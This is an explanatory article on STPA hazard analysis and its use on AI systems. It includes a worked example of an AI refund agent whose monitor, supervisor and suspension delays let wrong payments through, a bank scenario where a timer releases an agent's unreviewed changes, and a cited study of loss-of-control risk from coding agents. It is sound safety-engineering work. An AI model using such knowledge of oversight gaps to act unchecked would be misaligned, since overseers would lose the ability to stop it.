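# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI systems and the organisations that run them

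## What kind of failure is STPA built to find?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that tries to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers apply it to aircraft, cars, chemical plants and software, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems and the organisations that run them. An analyst lists the unacceptable outcomes, models who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for the commands and missing information that could lead to those outcomes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the theory behind the method in the early 2000s to account for accidents that older methods explained badly, especially those in which nothing had broken.

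### An accident without a broken part

One such accident happened at a chemical plant in England. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), retells it from a 1982 account by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that carried off the heat of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day, just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. It had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

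Every part, including the program, had done what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the release. A second, identical computer, the usual protection against breakdown, would not have helped either, because it would also have kept the cooling water flow fixed.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a contrasting textbook example. Moisture gets into a pressure tank and corrodes it until the metal gives way at operating pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. Each event leads directly to the next, and an engineer can break the chain at any link, with a metal that does not corrode, a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank. This is a component failure, because a part did not do what its specification required. The reactor case is an interaction failure, a loss that occurred although every part met its specification.

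### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component will behave as specified, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. In systems theory, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and does not belong to any one of them.

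A system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Operators who depart from written procedure are unreliable by definition, but they sometimes prevent an accident by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators followed the procedures they had learned, which helped cause the accident. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but when it does, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

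Engineers have long handled complexity by taking a system apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. This works for weight, but Leveson and Thomas say it works in general only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as in the whole, have no feedback loops connecting them, and interact in ways an analyst can examine one pair at a time. The reactor did not meet these conditions. The right amount of cooling water depended on what the computer had just done with the catalyst, and a gearbox with no part in the reaction determined whether the water would flow.

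Some of this argument is true by definition. If a part fails only when it departs from its requirements, a program that carries out a bad requirement has not failed, however bad the result. A sceptic could answer that whoever wrote the requirement failed, so every accident has a failed component somewhere. What counts as a failure matters less than how to prevent the accident. Reliability engineering treats failures as random events and guards against them with spares and stronger parts, which do not correct a bad requirement and may cause new problems. Leveson cites flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control system. All the software problems came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

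### STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative is an accident model, a general account of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident is a failure of control. To be safe, a system must stay within certain limits, called safety constraints, and an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces them. One constraint on the reactor might be that cooling must keep pace with the reaction whenever catalyst is present. The emergency instruction contradicted that constraint, and no other part of the plant enforced it.

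The model still includes broken parts among the things that control must handle, along with outside disturbances and unsafe interactions, but the inquiry does not stop at them. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, an O-ring failed to seal a small gap against hot gas. An account based on failures could end there, but Leveson also asks why the designers chose that seal, and why the launch went ahead despite the erosion of O-rings on earlier flights and the engineers' worries about cold weather.

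"Control" here includes interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance policies and laws. STAMP is a set of assumptions about what causes accidents. STPA turns those assumptions into a four-step procedure for finding possible accidents in advance. A companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies them to accidents that have already happened.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the feedback loop, the basic unit of control engineering. Another accident in the handbook illustrates all of it. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so the design keeps them locked until switches register weight on the wheels. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches did not activate and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied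 high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

| Term | Meaning | In the Moscow landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people with a stake in the system regard as unacceptable | Death or injury; a wrecked aircraft |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are at their worst | The aircraft does not slow down enough after touchdown |
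| Controller | A person, team, program or AI model that issues commands to something else | The pilots; the automatic lock on the reversers |
| Controlled process | Whatever a controller acts on, which may itself be another controller | The engines and reversers |
| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller about the controlled process | The signal from the weight-on-wheels switches |
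| Process model | What a controller believes about the state of the thing it controls | For the pilots, that the reversers would deploy; for the lock, that the aircraft was still in the air |
| Component failure | A part not doing what its own specification requires | None in the handbook's account; a leaking brake line would be one |
| Interaction failure | A loss that occurs although every part meets its own specification | The accident as a whole |

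The difference between a hazard and a loss depends on what the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers can't control. But they can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss.

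A person's process model is usually called a mental model. In software, the process model may be only a few stored variables. It can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a design error, or become wrong later because feedback is false, late or missing. In Moscow both process models were wrong, and each command was reasonable given the model behind it.

### Machines, managers and rules

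Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the same analysis outside aviation, to a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands that exploded during a restart in 2014. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this trapped the gas that was building up inside. Meanwhile, the operators increased the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. No instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

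Managers had let the operators write their own start-up instructions, although the operators lacked the experience and no safety engineers reviewed the instructions. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Dutch inspectors, short of resources, checked mainly that the right documents existed. Leveson guessed at some of management's reasons because the official report did not record them. Even so, the explosion is hard to explain from the equipment alone.

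Engineers call a system sociotechnical when people, organisations and machinery jointly determine what it does. An AI deployment fits this description. For example, a bank might use an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to change its computer code. Engineers tell the agent what they want, and a monitoring program checks each change and can hold it back. Managers decide how many people review the held changes, and the law and the bank's own policies constrain the managers. All these parts also affect one another. Engineers whose requests keep getting held up learn to phrase them differently, managers loosen the monitor after too many false alarms, and the model's developer may retrain the model on users' ratings.

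The imaginary bank could have an accident much like the reactor's. Suppose the monitor holds every change to the payment code for human approval, and a timer releases held changes after 24 hours so that work does not pile up. To save money, managers stop weekend reviews. On a Friday evening, an engineer asks for the wrong change, trusting the reviewer to catch any mistake, and the agent makes exactly the change requested. On Saturday evening, the timer releases it without anyone having reviewed it. The agent, the monitor and the timer all met their specifications, so testing any one of them would have found nothing wrong.

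Operators in modern plants mostly supervise automation instead of running the process themselves, which demands harder thinking and produces new kinds of mistakes. Leveson expects AI in process control to make these problems worse, though her 2026 paper has only one sentence on AI.

### Three methods for comparison

Fault tree analysis (FTA), like STPA, works backwards from an unwanted outcome. The analyst names one event, such as the failure of a main engine, and breaks it down into combinations of lower-level events joined by AND and OR (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, 2002). The tree shows which single faults are enough to cause the main event. If the analyst has probabilities for the lowest-level events, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the main event.

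Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. The analyst takes each component or process step, lists the ways it could fail to perform its function, and traces the effects upward. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), also provides for ranking the failures so an organisation can decide which to deal with first.

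Reverse stress testing comes from banking. The tester chooses a failure, such as the bank running out of capital, and searches for the scenarios that would produce it. With an AI system, the failure might be a content filter letting a forbidden answer through, and the tester would search for the inputs that cause this.

The older methods can account for people and software. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors in a fault tree, and the IEC standard covers human action and the interfaces between items. An analyst could have drawn a branch for the English reactor labelled "computer holds cooling water low after catalyst goes in", but would have had to think of that fault first. A fault tree contains only the faults its author judges realistic, and a list of parts and the ways they break would not suggest this one. Feedback is also awkward to represent in a tree, so the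 NASA handbook shows readers how to cut the loops. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA finds more than these methods in direct comparisons, but they developed STPA and are not neutral judges.

### From accident model to industry standard

Leveson's 2004 paper on STAMP appeared in *Safety Science*, and her book followed in 2012. A tutorial, *An STPA Primer* (2013), came out with several chapters unfinished. The 2018 handbook gave practitioners a fuller guide, and people at Boeing, Embraer, Ford, General Motors and the US Air Force commented on its drafts. According to Leveson in 2026, STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less so in chemical processing. The handbook also takes examples from nuclear power, where fault trees were in use long before STPA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a handbook on fault trees in 1981.

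Standardising STPA took longer than its promoters expected. In *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, Vernacchia (2025) describes chairing the task force at SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft. The group set out in 2018 to write a standard, without knowing how SAE distinguishes a standard from a recommended practice, and first published a recommended practice, which is the lesser document. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022) covered cars, and its revised *Recommended Practices* (2023) extended the guidance to any industry.

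The standard, J3307, followed in March 2025. It specifies what an STPA must contain, while the recommended practice explains how to carry one out, according to the MIT STAMP Workshop slides *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025). Vernacchia's group, whose members came from Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration, Google and Waymo, among others, used SAE's existing FMEA standard as its template. That helped when one committee member objected that J3307 should be only a recommended practice.

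SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) specifies the terminology, steps and expected deliverables. A company may use it to show that it has met a contract or a regulation. The standard covers machinery, organisational processes, healthcare research and the maintenance of online services such as Google Maps, where the controlled process is a map made entirely of data.

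## How does the analysis get from a loss to its causes?

The four steps of STPA are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the commands that would cause a hazard, and explain how each of those commands could come about. SAE's standard divides every step into sub-steps with their own objectives, according to the MIT STAMP Workshop slides.

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that reads customers' requests and issues refunds without asking anyone. All figures in this example are invented. Once an hour, a monitoring program compares the current refund rate with the usual rate and alerts a supervisor if it is much higher. The supervisor decides within 30 minutes whether to suspend the agent, and a suspension takes effect within 10 minutes. The retailer cannot accept losing more than £50,000 in a day on refunds it does not owe.

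The retailer's policy team gives the agent a new document that sets out a no-questions-asked refund policy. The team means the policy only for one faulty coffee machine, but the agent applies it to every product and issues 600 wrong refunds an hour, worth £100 each.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) suggest that the analyst list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what they value, and turn each answer into a loss. The losses need not involve injury. Leaked information, unhappy customers and an unfinished mission all count. The retailer has two:

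- L-1: The retailer loses more than £50,000 in a day on refunds it does not owe.
- L-2: Customers do not get money that the retailer owes them.

Analysts should state a loss without naming a component or a cause. "The agent misreads a policy" is one possible cause of L-1, and an analyst who listed it as a loss would probably overlook the others.

The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts that the designers can influence. For the retailer, these are the agent, the monitor, the supervisor, the policy team and the software that sends payments. Customers and their banks are outside. The hazards are states of everything inside the boundary, taken together, and each has a link to the losses it can lead to:

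- H-1: The refund operation pays out money the retailer does not owe. [L-1]
- H-2: The refund operation withholds money the retailer owes. [L-2]

STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes that hundreds of customers will ask for refunds every hour. If only a few ask, paying wrong refunds will cost much less than £50,000.

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard has to define what unsafe means. They also recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. If one is too broad to work with, the analyst can split it by asking what the system needs to control. For example, an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground may have braked too little, accelerated too much or steered badly.

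*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, adds a list of operating conditions at this point, because some dangers arise only when certain circumstances combine. The handbook leaves these conditions until the third step. The retailer's list might include sales, the weeks after Christmas, nights with one supervisor on duty, and the first day of any new policy.

The analyst then turns the hazards into safety constraints, usually by inverting them. If the hazard is that two aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance. Leveson and Thomas add another form for when that constraint has already broken down: if the aircraft do get too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a study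 of AI coding agents inside an AI company, also write constraints for recovery after a loss, which they call an informal type. For H-1, the three levels are:

- Prevent the hazard: The refund operation must not pay out money the retailer does not owe.
- Detect the hazard and leave it: If the operation does pay out such money, the retailer must notice and stop the payments before they exceed £50,000 in a day.
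- Recover after a loss: If the payments have exceeded £50,000, the retailer must stop them, find every wrong refund, reclaim what it can, and correct the cause before refunds resume.

None of these constraints specifies a solution. A constraint that required a faster monitor would rule out other solutions, such as a slower agent, too early.

### Who controls what

The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, with each controller above whatever it has authority over. Downward arrows are commands, upward arrows are feedback, and sideways arrows carry other information. The diagram describes functions, so "suspend the agent" is a better label than the name of the button or network that carries the command. A command arrow means only that there is a way to send the command, which may not arrive or be obeyed.

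Leveson and Thomas fill in the arrows by starting from each controller's responsibilities. One job of an aircraft's brake computer is to pulse the brakes in a skid. It has to detect the skid first, so it needs readings of wheel speed. The retailer's analyst can work through each controller in the same way.

| Controller | Responsibility | Command | What it must know | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
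| Policy team | Set the refund terms for each product | Issue a policy document to the agent | Which products the agent applies the document to | None |
| Supervisor | Stop the agent when it issues wrong refunds | Suspend the agent | Whether the refunds are wrong | The monitor's hourly check |
| AI agent | Pay customers what the retailer owes them | Issue a refund | What the customer bought and which terms apply | Order records and policy documents |

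The "None" in the top row is already a finding, because the policy team can change what the agent does but never learns how the agent has applied the document. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose such gaps. It can also reveal feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, or two controllers that can give the same machine conflicting orders.

The monitor has no row because it is part of the supervisor's feedback and cannot command anything. If it could suspend the agent by itself, it would be a controller, and the analyst would have to ask what happens when it does so at the wrong moment. Commands and feedback are not always easy to tell apart, but Leveson and Thomas say that confusing them usually has little effect on the results. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will not ask in the third step what happens if it comes late, but will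 ask in the fourth step, when looking at late feedback.

A diagram of a large system would be unreadable if the analyst drew everything at once. The analyst can first draw a flight crew of three as a single box, then add detail where the hazards require it. The analyst can usually leave out sensors and the devices that carry out commands until the fourth step.

### Unsafe control actions

No command is dangerous in all circumstances, or the designers would have left it out. An unsafe control action (UCA) is therefore always a command in a context. A well-formed UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the linked hazard. One of the retailer's would be:

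*The supervisor* (controller) *gives the command to suspend the agent* (control action) *too late* (type), *when wrong refunds have been going out for more than X minutes* (context) *[H-1]* (linked hazard).

The X is a deliberate placeholder for a limit that engineers still have to work out. Leveson and Thomas mark such limits "TBD", for "to be determined". In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes come on too late if they start more than "TBD seconds" after touchdown.

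For each command in the control structure, the analyst considers four types of UCA.

| Type | Agent: issue a refund | Supervisor: suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent does not issue a refund when the retailer owes one [H-2] | The supervisor does not suspend the agent while it is issuing wrong refunds [H-1] |
| Giving the command | The agent issues a refund when the retailer owes nothing, or issues more than the retailer owes [H-1] | The supervisor suspends the agent while it is working correctly and customers are waiting [H-2] |
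| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a refund before the customer has returned goods that the terms require back [H-1] | The supervisor suspends the agent more than X minutes after wrong refunds begin [H-1] |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Does not apply | The supervisor lifts the suspension before anyone has corrected the cause [H-1], or keeps it in place long afterwards [H-2] |

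The last type applies only to commands that go on for some time, such as a suspension, and not to single events such as a refund. If the supervisor's software had separate buttons for suspending and resuming, each press would also be a single event, and the analyst would record a suspension that ended too soon as a resume command given too early.

A full table would include the policy team. Its UCA is to issue a document without specifying which product the document covers, when the agent handles many products.

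The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's view of it. "The agent issues a refund because it treats the policy as general" mixes the UCA with its cause, which the analyst should leave to the fourth step. A UCA stays in the table even when there is a safeguard against it. The supervisor may well catch the agent's mistakes, but the retailer would still prefer the agent not to make them, and in the worst case the safeguard fails.

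Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analysis can still be incomplete, because the table will omit any context the analyst did not think of and any command missing from the control structure. For example, an analyst who left the policy team out of the diagram would never consider the document where the problem started.

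Inverting each unsafe control action (UCA) gives a rule for one controller. For example, the supervisor must suspend the agent within X minutes of the first wrong refund.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how the hazard could come about. The handbook has two groups of explanations: reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command, and reasons why a safe command would not have its proper effect. Berger finds the handbook rather vague on this step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a similar complaint, that writing scenarios feels ad hoc compared with the strict form of the UCAs. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, responds with four classes of scenario and a template for each class and type of UCA. Applied to a suspension that comes too late, they look like this:

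| Class | General form for a late command | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe command despite correct feedback | The controller has the right information in time but acts late | The monitor raises the alarm, and the supervisor takes 30 minutes to decide |
| 2. Unsafe command from bad feedback | The danger is real, but the information is late, wrong or missing | Wrong refunds go out for up to 60 minutes before the monitor's next check |
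| 3. Correct command not carried out | The controller acts in time, but the command arrives late or not at all | The command waits up to 10 minutes to reach the agent |
| 4. Correct command received but without the expected effect | The command arrives in time, but the process responds late or wrongly | The agent stops, but the payment software keeps paying refunds already in its queue |

Thomas also offers a model of how a controller makes decisions, for use when its information was correct. The analyst checks the controller's responsibilities, its rules for deciding, its process model, how it interprets new information, what state it is in, and whether other information influenced it towards a different decision. The supervisor might take the full 30 minutes because company rules require a second manager's approval, because the last three alarms were false, or because head office has just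 demanded faster refunds. This part of the search covers only the controller itself. If the analyst concludes that a misleading sales report delayed the decision, the reasons the report was misleading belong under bad feedback.

Correct information can still produce a false process model. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's wheels briefly stop turning during anti-skid braking. The sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, but the brake computer treats the aircraft as stopped and withholds the brakes while it is still moving down the runway.

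To find commands that are not carried out correctly, the analyst assumes that the controller did everything right and asks how the hazard could still occur. For example, the agent might correctly order one refund but lose its connection before confirmation arrives. If the payment software then sends the money again, the customer gets two refunds. An attacker can deliberately cause many of the same scenarios, so Leveson and Thomas cover security by asking at each point whether someone could forge, block or alter the information.

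The class of a scenario affects the remedy. Suppose the coffee machine document never mentions coffee machines, because the people who wrote it deal with nothing else. The agent then has information that was accurate in its original context but does not apply to toasters. Carlucci and colleagues also list this pattern for coding agents. This is an unsafe command from bad feedback, a class in which Thomas includes other inputs. The retailer could fix it by labelling its documents. If the document did name the coffee machine and the agent ignored that line, the information would be correct and better labels would not help.

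### Looking for causes when nothing has failed

Thomas requires the analyst to look in every class for causes that involve no failure, as well as for failures. His example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's computer had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown, which sensors in the landing legs detected from vibration. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they shook enough to set off the sensors. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but the computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

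To find such a scenario in advance, Thomas assumes that the lander is in the air and that the signal indicates it has landed. If the sensors are working, they must be registering vibration. The analyst can then ask the engineers what could shake the legs while the lander is still in the air. Unfolding the legs could do it, as could the jolt of the parachute. An analyst who asked only how likely three sensors were to fail at once could calculate a reassuringly small probability and never ask about vibration.

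Thomas knew how the lander crashed when he prepared the example, so it illustrates the reasoning but cannot show that an analyst would have found the cause before the crash. The same reasoning applies easily to the retailer's monitor. Wrong refunds are going out, but the monitor is working as specified and has raised no alarm. Either the next check is not yet due, or the rate of refunds looks normal. An extra 600 refunds an hour might look normal just after Christmas, when customers return unwanted presents in large numbers. In that case, the fault could last much longer than an hour.

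Thomas has the analyst propose solutions twice, first for the broad scenarios and again after finding detailed causes. For the lander, a broad solution would be to check the touchdown signal against the radar altimeter. Once the analyst knows about the legs, they can propose more specific solutions, such as ignoring touchdown signals until late in the descent or filtering out very short ones. Thomas reports that on one real project, specialists supplied a set of detailed causes in under 15 minutes.

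Thomas says that the procedure has found critical scenarios that people had overlooked in every application so far, including projects in aviation, nuclear power, cars and software. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a second look with almost any method might find something new, and Thomas designed the procedure himself. He concedes that the procedure takes longer to learn, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. The MIT STAMP Workshop slides cite the procedure as an example of the improvements that users of the standard should keep up with.

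### Adding up the delays

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes instead of writing a scenario, because a list hides how the causes combine and reduces STPA to something like FMEA. For the retailer, such a list might be "slow check, slow decision, slow suspension", whereas a scenario would put these steps in order. Each step keeps to its own time limit, so testing each one against its limit would find no fault.

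Suppose the agent begins applying the coffee machine terms to everything just after the 9:00 check. At 10:00, the monitor finds the rate too high and alerts the supervisor, who orders a suspension at 10:30. The agent stops at 10:40. The cost is:

exposure = rate × value × (detection time + decision time + action time)

At 600 refunds an hour, the agent issues 10 a minute:

10 refunds a minute × £100 × (60 + 30 + 10) minutes = £100,000

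After 100 minutes, the agent has issued 1,000 wrong refunds and cost the retailer twice what it can accept. The formula is ordinary arithmetic and not part of STPA, but the analyst needs the control structure and the scenarios to know which times to add together.

Two UCAs combine here. The agent issues refunds that the retailer does not owe, because of bad information about the policy. The supervisor then suspends the agent too late, because the feedback and the decision are both slow and the command takes another 10 minutes to arrive. Thomas's classes help an analyst find each of these causes, but an analyst who works through the classes separately could still miss their combined effect.

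At £1,000 a minute, wrong refunds reach the retailer's limit after 50 minutes, so detection, decision and action may take at most 50 minutes altogether. If the retailer has to keep the existing delays, it can slow the agent down instead:

£50,000 ÷ (£100 × 100 minutes) = 5 refunds a minute, or 300 an hour

The 50 minutes also determine X. A suspension takes 10 minutes to work, so the supervisor must order it within 40 minutes of the first wrong refund. If the decision takes 30 of those minutes, the monitor has to check every 10 minutes. Pressing the supervisor to decide faster would not be enough, because the hourly check alone could let through £60,000 in wrong refunds even if the decision and the suspension were instantaneous.

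The worst case is 100 minutes. If the fault began just before a check, the agent would stop after 40 minutes, having issued £40,000 in wrong refunds, which is within the retailer's limit. But if the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment in the hour, and the other delays are as long as their limits allow, the cost will exceed £50,000 five times out of six.

Vehicles raise the same problem, with distance in place of money. Berger's example is a driverless work machine that travels at up to 30 km/h and needs about 15 metres to stop on dry asphalt. Its safety sensors detect a person up to 4 metres away. Berger assumes that the machine can stop within the distance it can observe. At full speed, it would have to rely on its other sensors, lidar and radar, to do so.

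Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar hazard for coding agents, which may work faster than their overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Their constraint requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", but a time and a speed can't be compared directly. A limit on the acceptable harm, like the retailer's £50,000, makes them comparable.

The links between the steps make such requirements easier to maintain. Anyone who wonders why the monitor has to check every 10 minutes can follow the links back to the late suspension, the hazard of wrong refunds and the £50,000 loss. If the average refund later rises to £200, they can see that the total time allowed falls to 25 minutes.

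A control that prevents one hazard can cause another. A cap of 300 refunds an hour would have to cover every refund, because the agent cannot identify the wrong ones. On a busy day, customers would then wait for money the retailer owes them, which is the other hazard. The cap should also limit the amount paid out, since 300 refunds an hour at £400 each would cost £200,000 in 100 minutes.

The cap might even stop the monitor from detecting the fault. If the monitor raises the alarm only above 400 refunds an hour, the capped rate would never trigger it, and the agent could issue £30,000 of wrong refunds every hour without anyone noticing. The cap of 300 is safe only if the monitor can still detect the fault within an hour. So after adding the cap, the analyst has to return to the third step and ask again what could keep the supervisor from suspending the agent in time.

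## How has STPA been adapted to machine learning?

The programmers of the English reactor's computer worked from written instructions, which an analyst could have compared with what the plant needed. A machine learning model has no such instructions. Its developers choose the data, the type of model and the score that training should improve, and its behaviour results from those choices. This makes STPA's vocabulary harder to apply. A component fails when it departs from its specification, but nobody specifies in advance what a medical model should predict for each patient. At most, the developers set a target, such as the share of cases the model must detect, and a model can meet it and still be wrong about many patients.

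Researchers who have applied STPA to such models have mostly kept its four steps and changed what the analyst looks for in each.

### Development decisions as commands

One early solution was to treat the developers' decisions as control actions. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) did this for a facial recognition system of the kind that American police use to identify suspects. Its diagram shows the development team as the controller of three processes: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and monitoring it after release. A choice of photographs can then be analysed as an unsafe control action, just as a command to a valve can.

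They also changed one of the four types of unsafe control action. "Stopping too soon or continuing too long" means little when the action is choosing data, so they asked whether the developers did too much or too little. If the developers update the database of faces too rarely, people age and stop resembling their photographs. If they update it too often, mislabelled or tampered photographs are more likely to get in.

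Their other system scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. American states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, and most of these require doctors and pharmacists to check such a score before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues found that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a score based on machine learning.

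The team listed more than 30 losses for the drug score and merged them into five groups. These included death, untreated pain, damage to a patient's job or reputation, unequal treatment of social groups, and pressure on patients to buy drugs illegally. The team derived 13 unsafe control actions, linked to 11 hazards, from two of the system's seven main control loops. For facial recognition, it found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. It separated losses to individuals, such as a missed job after a wrongful arrest, from losses to society, such as declining confidence in the courts.

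Jatho and colleagues' most serious finding about the drug score was that it targets drug diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs, whereas states wanted to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. Doctors who see a high score may refuse to treat a patient's pain, partly because all their patients' scores reflect on them. Refusing reduces diversion, but the patient may then turn to illegal drugs, which carry a higher risk of fatal overdose.

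National statistics fit this account, because prescribing and diversion fell as the programmes spread while overdose deaths rose. But the statistics cannot separate the effect of the scores from other changes, including the spread of illicit fentanyl. The scores' target is also uncertain, because the team worked from public documents without access to the scoring system or its data, and some state manuals describe the score's main variables as predictors of accidental overdose death.

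The errors matter more because so many people receive a score. Jatho and colleagues cite research by the economist A. E. Kilby on models built from similar data. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% needed help, and that 11% made up 37% of all the patients who needed it. In a population of 100,000, such a model would flag 1,000 patients, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 190 who needed help. Facial recognition has the same problem even when it is much more accurate. A system that is right 99.9% of the time would misidentify 5,400 people if police used it once on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults.

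None of this shows that STPA discovers unknown problems. Other researchers had already identified the drug score's mismatch. Jatho and colleagues reply that the original discovery took substantial research, whereas the problem came up in the first steps of STPA, but they knew of that research when they began. They also say that their analysis "mechanically" produces scenarios such as the arrest of an innocent person who resembles a suspect and is wrongly identified by a witness. A table of unsafe control actions can prompt someone to think of a false match, but that person still has to think of the mistaken witness. The team admits that the results depend heavily on the experts taking part, and that it spent considerable time deciding how much detail to model.

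### Three systems, nine diagrams

A guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) makes more changes to the method. Its developers wrote it after applying STPA to three systems that use different kinds of machine learning. They first circulated it in 2024 and have since revised it.

| System | What it does | Sources of information | Boundaries of the three analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
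| Sepsis alarm | Predicts a dangerous infection in preterm infants at a Dutch hospital | Published articles and two experts who helped build the model | Preparing the data; building and evaluating the model; using it on the ward |
| Insulin controller | Chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes | Regular meetings over six months with two experts in reinforcement learning, one of whom had worked closely with doctors | Running the algorithm in an artificial pancreas; designing it in simulation; caring for the patient |
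| Text-to-image tool | Turns written prompts into pictures for a film-maker's storyboard | Workshops with 15 people, interviews with eight, and a public description of the training data for Parti, a Google model | Preparing the data; combining the model with content filters; making a video for a client |

Neither medical system was being used to treat patients. The sepsis model ran in the background while doctors worked without it, and the insulin controller was still a research project. The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries different actions and learns which ones earn a reward, here for keeping blood glucose at a healthy level.

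One lead analyst carried out the ordinary STPA steps within each boundary and drew a control diagram for each, nine in total. For the text-to-image tool, each boundary took 10 to 12 hours. The lead analyst then compared the hazards with published research and consulted experts, and the co-authors reviewed every analysis. These checks can catch implausible hazards and well-known ones that the analyst forgot, but they are less likely to reveal hazards that nobody has described before. No second team analysed the same systems for comparison.

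### Where the standard steps did not fit

The storyboarding case had no obvious physical danger. Artists told the researchers that they valued creativity, diverse images and tools that anyone could use, so the analyst listed the loss of each. PHASE therefore has analysts consider three kinds of loss: threats to life or property, poor performance, and social harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. It takes its categories of social harm from a published list, which includes demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair allocation of opportunities and worse service for some users.

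The STPA handbook already allows a loss to be anything that stakeholders value. PHASE adds a checklist that makes omissions easier to notice. The new losses are harder to turn into requirements. The retailer could put a figure on the loss it would not accept, but nobody can say as precisely how much creativity an artist may lose. Preventing one loss may also cause another, as when a strict content filter protects a company's reputation but also blocks legitimate artistic images.

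PHASE also changes where analysts draw the boundary. Developers of image models said they could not fully see or control what a model had learned, so a boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone could change. The analyst therefore drew the boundaries around activities the developers could control, which were filtering the training data, blocking prompts and deciding what to release. For the artist, a boundary around "using the tool" was too vague, because people can use it for almost anything. The analyst instead drew it around making one video for one client, which involved specific decisions such as which prompts to enter and whether to publish the result.

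Many of the problems arose between teams. To prepare the training data, a "responsible ML" team sets requirements for filtering out harmful images, and a product team builds the filters. The analyst found 22 unsafe control actions in this step. In one scenario, the first team has too many reviews to finish and delivers its requirements late. The product team goes ahead with old filters, so harmful images stay in the data. Testing the filters against their existing requirements would not reveal this, because those requirements are out of date.

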